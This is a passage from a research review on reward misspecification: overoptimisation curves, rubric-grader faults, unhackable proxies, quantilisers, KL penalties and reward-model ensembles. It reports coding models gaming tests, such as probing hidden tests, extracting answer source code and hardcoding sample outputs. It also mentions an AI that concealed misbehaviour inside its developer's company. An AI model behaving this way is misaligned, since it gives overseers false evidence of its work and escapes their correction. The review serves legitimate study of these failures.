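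We could say that a proxy like that omits conciseness, gives length too much weight, or measures thoroughness badly. Nobody wrote it as a list of goods with weights, so the experiment can't show which description is right. The experiment also covers only the gap between the proxy and its labels. There is a second gap if people's choices don't reflect what they want, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work.

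Later research has extended these curves to training methods that adjust the language model directly to people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the true score. Overoptimisation therefore occurs even without a separate reward model, and it persisted after correcting for length. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the proxy's accuracy among the best answers matters, rather than its average accuracy. That makes sense, because a strong optimiser mostly selects answers the proxy ranks highest.

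Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak true score depends on the amount of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and found that the peak true score grows roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Across that range, a 500-fold increase in data raises √(log M) by only about 40%. For their smallest proxy, log M fits about equally well, so the exact form is uncertain, but the returns from extra data diminish quickly under either form.

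### Coding models and their tests

Much of the evidence on *reward hacking*, or raising a score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, now comes from coding models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

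| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Its standard method is the first, and discarding the attempts leaves no data at all for several of the long tasks. So one decision about what counts as completing a task changes the result at least 24-fold. (METR wrote the post under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI a right of review. It says the review didn't change its conclusions.)

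METR's examples of cheating point to different mechanisms. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. If it had then written a program that passed those tests but failed on other inputs, the tests would not have correctly measured whether the program works. In another task, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. A program copied from that source might work perfectly, but the score leaves out the requirement that the model solve the problem itself. That is closer to an omitted value than to a faulty measurement. METR tested a finished model, so its results don't show whether training rewarded such behaviour, and it thinks the wording of tasks and prompts also affects how often models cheat.

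Experiments that train models with a known loophole can isolate faulty measurement. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) counts an answer as a hack only if it earns the reward while the loophole is open and fails once the loophole is closed. When the loophole is a hint that reveals the answer, the researchers replace it with a wrong hint and check whether the model gets the problem wrong. Only the means of scoring changes, so a missing value or a wrong weight could not explain the difference.

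*Countdown-Code* (2026) finds that models that learned to cheat in one test environment also cheated on two other sets of coding problems, though less on the harder set. By contrast, *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which ran eight coding models three times on each of twenty tasks, reports that models attempted to cheat on all but two tasks, and that more models generally did so when a task was hard. The findings are compatible because *Countdown-Code* counts only answers that passed the visible tests, while *Coding or Cheating?* counts attempts. Models are probably more likely to try cheating on a hard problem but less likely to succeed.

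*X-Coder* (2026) describes a model whose hacking hardly affected its score, because the measurement was good. The developers read 700 answers that their model gave to programming problems and found a hack in 60 of them. In 56 cases, the model had written the sample inputs and outputs into its program. But 59 of the 60 programs failed every hidden test. The model may have hacked as a last resort on problems it couldn't solve.

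Reward hacking also depends on how clearly a problem is stated. *EvilGenie* (2025) gave problems to three commercial coding agents, which wrote the test cases into their programs in at most 2.1% of 145 clearly stated problems, but reward hacking was far more common on ambiguous ones. The instructions can be as much at fault as the tests. If they allow several programs but the tests accept only one, an honest attempt can fail, and fitting the program to the tests may be the only reliable way to pass.

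The evidence on whether hacking is declining is mixed. *EvilGenie* reports that it declined in successive Anthropic reasoning models as they became more capable, and *Coding or Cheating?* concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the problems that users reported in earlier ones. However, METR found a record rate of hacking in GPT-5.6 Sol. A decline is also hard to interpret. METR says it could become more worried if future models hacked much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

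Cases outside experiments include video recommendations that maximised watch time while reducing users' satisfaction, and an AI model that concealed misbehaviour inside its developer's company. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy note in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) that most published examples of reward hacking are benign and designers can typically fix them by changing the objective.

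### Lenient graders and incomplete rubrics

Rubrics make it easier to separate the mechanisms, because researchers can change the grader without changing the criteria or weights. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a known fault into the grader, which added half a point whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or particular words. They tracked the score without the bonus separately.

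Researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on two sets of tasks, using a grader with one of four biases each time. Each bias added a bonus to the score when an answer had a certain feature. In six of the eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bias, and the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it stalled or fell. On instruction-following tasks, this began after 116 training steps when the grader favoured certain words and after 478 when it favoured self-praise. The model learned to exploit a bias sooner if the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. Such biases are therefore probably the most dangerous, and the hardest for a designer to notice.

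The damage can be large. On HealthBench, the set of clinical conversations described earlier, the untrained model scored 42.8. Training with the clean grader raised the score to 47.4, while training with the grader that gave higher scores for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Both graders used the same rubrics, so the difference is due to the faulty measurement alone.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied naturally occurring faults. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different companies checked the grading against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the grader newly marked as satisfied and measured the share, by weight, that all three checkers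 rejected.

| Grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

The most common error was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one that gives a dose when the criterion asks for a dose and a reason. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but both made almost the same mix of errors. So a better grader greatly reduces the problem but does not remove it.

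They then asked whether the rubric was at fault even when the grading was good. Three checkers compared answers from the model trained on medical questions with the strong grader against the original model's answers. The checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a seven-point scale, changed as follows.

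| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics explain much of this pattern. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The trained model wrote much longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

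Conciseness was probably an omitted value, but factual correctness is a less clear case. The rubrics included correctness but may have given it too little weight. Many criteria also measured it poorly, because they gave credit for mentioning a fact without checking whether the rest of the answer was true. Testing these two explanations would require retraining the model with different weights and then with new criteria, as Mahmoud and colleagues suggest. They trained each version only once, and all the judges were language models that may share blind spots.

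Training on rubrics can make answers shorter. In *Autorubric*'s experiment, average length fell by a third, from 1,097 to 733 tokens. The answers improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts remained unsolved.

### When the true score depends on a rate

Few experiments directly test incommensurable values, and none of those above does. To show that a proxy has failed, researchers need a true score to compare it with, and that score is nearly always a single number. Gao and colleagues' gold model can't leave two answers unranked, so we can't use their curves to learn about people who do.

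In Pan and colleagues' insulin simulation, whether the larger network failed depends on the choice of true reward. The network's treatment lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. They priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, and found that the safer treatment cost more in total. This counts as a failure because they defined the true reward as the expected bill for a patient with little money. A richer patient might gladly pay for the lower risk. If both patients' ways of trading money against health are permissible, the two treatments are an unranked pair, and the larger network hasn't made anything worse.

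Mahmoud and colleagues' result is less sensitive to the rate. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while correctness, relevance and conciseness fell by 4.86 points between them. In a weighted sum where those three count equally, completeness would have to count more than 4.5 times as much as each of them for the trained model to come out ahead. Some doctors may care most about completeness, but few would accept that rate, so the original model's answers are probably better on any reasonable weighting. (This assumes that a point means roughly the same on each scale.)

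In a direct test, researchers could choose a range of permissible rates before training, then train one system at a rate inside the range and another at a rate outside it. A system would fail only if it ended up worse than it started at every rate in the range. If the earlier analysis is right, the first system should pass as long as training improves its score and the permissible range doesn't shift. The second could fail even though its objective leaves nothing out.

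## How much specification is enough, and what limiting optimisation achieves

An objective that ranks every policy exactly as its designers do is safe to maximise, but designers can rarely write one. A less exact objective may still be safe to maximise under some conditions. Where it isn't, designers can limit how hard the system optimises it.

### Proxies that can never mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proposes a strict test. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising it can never lower the true reward. The proxy doesn't have to be exact, because it may treat two policies as equal when the true reward doesn't.

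Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that leaves out the kitchen passes the test, provided the robot never randomises. A proxy that counts only the attic fails, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy with the wrong weights can also pass. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a proxy that counts them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, that proxy fails, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning only the kitchen.

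These passes depend on the robot having only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. Suppose it can also clean the whole house with probability 1/6 and otherwise do nothing.

| Policy | Proxy without the kitchen | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| Clean everything with probability 1/6 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The proxy now ranks the two policies the wrong way round. Skalse and colleagues use mixtures like this to show that when a robot can randomise freely, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or be trivial, meaning that one of the two rewards scores every policy the same. They prove the same result for stationary policies. It still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only those that rarely randomise.

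For any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, however, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor exact. We can find one by changing the reward gradually until it is about to reverse some comparison. At that point the two policies tie, which is allowed. With finitely many policies, there are gaps between the scores, so a small error in a weight may not reverse any comparison. If the set also includes mixtures of the policies, they fill the gaps, and any error reverses the order of some pair.

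Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable if people's broader values are the true reward. But a reward can be hackable without being likely to cause harm. A reward for washing dishes is hackable partly because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, and no dishwashing robot will come across that policy in training. In the hospital example, giving company half its correct weight also made the proxy hackable but did little harm.

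The test also assumes that a single reward function captures what people want. Suppose instead that their values are compatible with a range of trade-off rates, and that a proxy misleads only if it ranks one policy above another that is better at every rate in that range. Any weighted sum that uses a rate in the range then passes, as in the restaurant example, even if the robot can randomise. Skalse and colleagues don't consider this case, but it suggests that designers need an exact rate only if people's values determine one.

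### How many bits a safe objective takes

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues estimate how much designers must tell a very capable agent about what they want. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, not how the agent brought them about. Their example is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so the tests still pass. Designers could rule out either trick once they knew about it, but there may be too many tricks to list.

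In the model, designers first fix the proxy. The agent then learns everything about its environment and maximises the proxy. The model measures in bits how much the proxy reveals about the true reward. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, so a person's choice between two given answers supplies at most one bit.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance.

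- **An uninformed policy** contains no information about the environment or about what people want. A humanoid robot run by an untrained network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The best expected result of such a policy is the upper baseline.
- **An uninformed reward** contains no such information either, but a fully informed agent maximises it. The agent might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. The best expected result of such a reward is the lower baseline.

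A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold, v, somewhere between the two. Let b be the lower baseline plus half the standard deviation of the results behind it. Let p be the highest probability, over all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. Theorem 1 says that avoiding catastrophe takes at least

(1 / p) × [v log₂(v / b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v) / (1 − b))]

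bits. With v = 0.5 and b = 0.001, the part in square brackets is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

The factor 1/p arises because designers don't know which outcomes will be possible. Suppose the outcomes fall into a million groups and only one group will be possible. The agent will pick the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome highest in most of the million groups.

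The theorem also requires that the true rewards of different outcomes be independent draws from the same distribution, and that which outcomes the agent can bring about be unrelated to what people want. A critic would probably reject the first condition, because it implies that learning how bad it is to wake one patient wouldn't help us judge how bad it is to wake the patient in the next bed. Real values have patterns, and a rule such as "wake nobody" covers a vast number of outcomes in very few bits.

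Marklund and colleagues reply with Theorem 2, which groups similar outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and p becomes the probability of reaching a cell. They argue that p may stay just as small, but this assumes that the outcomes in a cell are all equally attainable, which seems wrong for a cell like "nobody wakes tonight". A quiet night with every movement of the robot specified may be possible in only a few buildings, but some quiet night is possible in almost all of them. For a cell like that, p is close to 1 and the lower bound is only a few bits.

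Their estimate for the grid agent is also open to doubt. They suppose that specifying one outcome takes terabytes and that a safe proxy needs millions or billions of outcomes, but the theorem counts only the information that separates safe outcomes from unsafe ones, which may be far less than a full description. For the part in square brackets to reach a trillion bits at v = 0.5, b would have to be about 2 to the power of minus two trillion.

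The condition about what is possible is doubtful too, since people build hospitals and power stations to make good outcomes easier to reach. Designers also don't have to fix the proxy in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from feedback as it works, a case their theorem doesn't cover. The theorem is best read as a warning about agents that receive a fixed objective, face an unfamiliar world and can't generalise well from what people have told them.

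Their third theorem concerns weaker optimisation. The agent now maximises the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the best uninformed policies. As long as some of those policies may turn out better than others, the agent can beat the upper baseline with a proxy that carries any amount of information above zero. But the theorem proves only that a suitable proxy and optimisation strength exist. Engineers who can see only the proxy score can't tell when they have passed the best strength.

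Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy later changed the definition of catastrophe in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). They call their earlier lower baseline "problematic" because it depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve in a given environment. The new upper baseline is the value people get if nobody deploys the agent. The new lower baseline, called orthogonal value, is the value of a course of events that is unrelated to what people want and that the shortest possible program can describe. In *Minecraft*, a game where players build cities out of blocks, this might be a world of randomly arranged blocks or of empty air.

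Performance is then η-catastrophic if it falls at least a fraction η of the way from the upper baseline to the lower one. In a small grid example, the baselines are about 7.8 and 0, so a result of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic. A robot that breaks a vase does harm, but its performance falls only a tiny fraction of the way. The definition depends on the programming language, although Marklund and colleagues expect similar results with all common languages. The new paper doesn't re-prove the theorem about bits for these baselines.

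### Sampling from trusted behaviour

If designers can't write a safe objective, they can have the system optimise less. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantiliser*, which picks at random from the best few options in a distribution people trust. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, illustrates the danger of maximising instead with the example of a share-trading system that ignores whether it crashes the market.

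Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 delivery plans that its porters have used, which woke 300 patients in total, or 0.3 per plan on average. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 ranks the plans by speed and picks one of the fastest 100 at random. Even if those 100 plans woke all 300 patients, the quantiliser would wake 3 patients on average, ten times as many as the porters. In general, the expected harm that the speed ranking ignores is at most 1/q times what it was with the porters, because no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. A maximiser would pick the fastest plan, which might have woken all 300 patients.

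Best-of-n sampling, which Gao and colleagues used to test reward models, has a similar guarantee. Picking the best of n answers makes no answer more than n times as likely as it would be in a single draw, so with 1,000 answers per prompt the expected hidden harm can be up to 1,000 times as high.

The guarantee has several weaknesses.

- **It multiplies existing risks.** If one trusted plan in a million would burn down the hospital, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 might choose it once in 100,000 times.
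- **It covers harms but not lost benefits.** If porters usually chat with patients and the fastest 100 plans leave no time for it, the robot provides no company at all. Designers can restore the bound by counting any shortfall in company as a cost.
- **It weakens with repetition.** If the robot makes ten choices in a row and takes each from the top tenth, some sequences could become 10 billion times as likely. Ranking whole plans avoids this.

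A quantiliser also can't select a plan that has zero probability in the trusted distribution. A smaller q makes deliveries faster but weakens the guarantee, and designers have to choose q without knowing how large the hidden harms are.

### Penalties for moving away

In RLHF, developers usually limit optimisation with a penalty. The language model maximises

expected proxy reward − β × KL divergence from the original model,

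where β sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that the reward model's errors stay small on answers like those the original model would write. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise.

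Suppose the probability of an error above x is 1/x³ in a heavy-tailed case and e^(−x) in a light-tailed one. The language model raises its proxy score by about 10 points by occasionally writing an answer with a huge error in its favour.

| Size of error | How often the model seeks it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 answer in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
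| Above 1,000,000 | 1 answer in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the errors have a heavy tail, the model can gain the same 10 points with almost no penalty by seeking larger errors less often. Nearly all of its answers stay the same, so their average true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that a model can reach any proxy score this way with arbitrarily small divergence. With a light tail, this doesn't work because making rare answers more likely adds too much divergence. If the errors are also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises expected true value without limit.

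Heavy tails also weaken quantilisers. Kwa and colleagues study a system that picks at random among all options above a proxy threshold, as a quantiliser does. If the errors are independent of true value and have much heavier tails, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true value of the selected options back to the average before selection, because their proxy scores are high only because of errors.

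Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, by scoring tens of thousands of sequences and searching for ones with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light-tailed scores. Replacing 1% of answers with the best sequence they found would have produced a divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They couldn't search every sequence, though, and larger or newer reward models might differ.

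Light tails are not enough if errors depend on true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large random errors on ordinary ones. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but strong selection favours ordinary answers that the model happens to overrate, so true value can't rise beyond the ordinary range. Some dependence between errors and true value may explain why Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall.

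Developers can prevent the heavy-tailed failure by capping the reward, but a cap can introduce another error. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to limit a loss to a million dollars rather than a billion. Kwa and colleagues also stress that they prove only that bad policies with low divergence exist, not that training will find them.

### Acting cautiously where objectives disagree

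Quantilisers and divergence penalties limit how strongly a system optimises in every situation, while other methods do so only where its objective is in doubt. Inverse reward design, for example, treats a written reward as evidence of what the designers want in the situations they had in mind when they wrote it.

1. Engineers write a reward that produces good behaviour in a test building.
2. The system considers many candidates for the true reward. A candidate becomes more probable if the behaviour in the test building would score well on it.
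3. In a new building, the system avoids plans that score badly on any plausible candidate.

Suppose nobody slept near the test corridors, so the robot would have taken the same routes whether waking a patient counted as 0 seconds of delay, 20 seconds, or anything in between. In a new ward, the short corridor saves 60 seconds but wakes four patients. Its advantage over the long corridor is between −20 and +60 seconds, so a cautious robot takes the long corridor. If only two patients slept there, the advantage would be at least 20 seconds, and the robot would take the short corridor.

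Developers apply the same caution to learned rewards by using ensembles. They train several reward models, often on the same choices but from different random starting points, and use the lowest score or subtract points when the scores differ.

A system can guarantee a result at least as good as a fallback, such as the long corridor, if the true reward is among its candidate reward functions. It calculates each plan's gain over the fallback under every candidate, then picks the plan whose smallest gain is largest. The fallback's own gain is always zero, so the chosen plan's smallest gain is never negative.

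The guarantee fails if the true reward isn't among the candidates. If no candidate includes noise, they will all score the short corridor highest. Reward models trained on the same data can also share an error, such as scoring long answers too highly, and then they all favour the wrong answer. Adding more candidates helps but makes the system more cautious. If waking a patient might count as much as a 1,000-second delay, the robot will hardly ever leave the long corridor.

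### Whether caution suits incommensurable values

An ensemble can also hold several permissible trade-off rates, as in Wang's proposal for recognising hard choices. The guarantee still holds, because the chosen plan is at least as good as the fallback at every permissible rate. But disagreement within the ensemble has a different meaning here, and should be treated differently as data arrive.

Suppose the ensemble's rates run from 10 to 20 seconds per woken patient, and the staff can answer questions. If one correct rate exists, each reliable answer can halve the range. For example, if the staff say that waking four patients is worse than a 60-second delay, the rate must be above 15. Ten such answers would narrow the range to about a hundredth of a second.

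If every rate from 10 to 20 is permissible, the staff will answer every question inside that range by saying that neither option is better. But if the questionnaire forces a choice, their answers will split. The Bradley-Terry model treats the split as error around one true rate, and its estimate narrows to a figure near 15 as the answers accumulate. All members of an ensemble trained on this data will converge near 15, so their disagreement will disappear even though the staff's values haven't changed.

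This mistake does limited harm, since 15 is a permissible rate. The system merely stops recognising hard choices and so no longer hands them to the staff. The opposite mistake, treating the whole range as permissible when only one rate is correct, can do more harm. Designers who make it will stop gathering evidence and may keep a wrong rate. In the restaurant example with a straight frontier, that could lose half the attainable value.

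Caution is also less useful when several rates are permissible, because any plan that is best at one of them is acceptable, and asking the staff helps only if they want to make the choice themselves. If there is a correct rate and the designers do not know it, the cautious plan protects against a loss, and asking the staff may be worth the delay. When several rates are permissible, the fallback rule is also biased towards whichever plan the designers named as the fallback, because it keeps that plan in every hard choice, where no other plan is at least as good at every rate.

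Designers will often face both kinds of disagreement, because they won't know exactly where the permissible range begins and ends. They might first estimate that the lower end is between 5 and 12 seconds and the upper end between 18 and 30. Questions that allow the answer "neither is better" can narrow these estimates towards 10 and 20, but the range from 10 to 20 will remain however many questions the staff answer.
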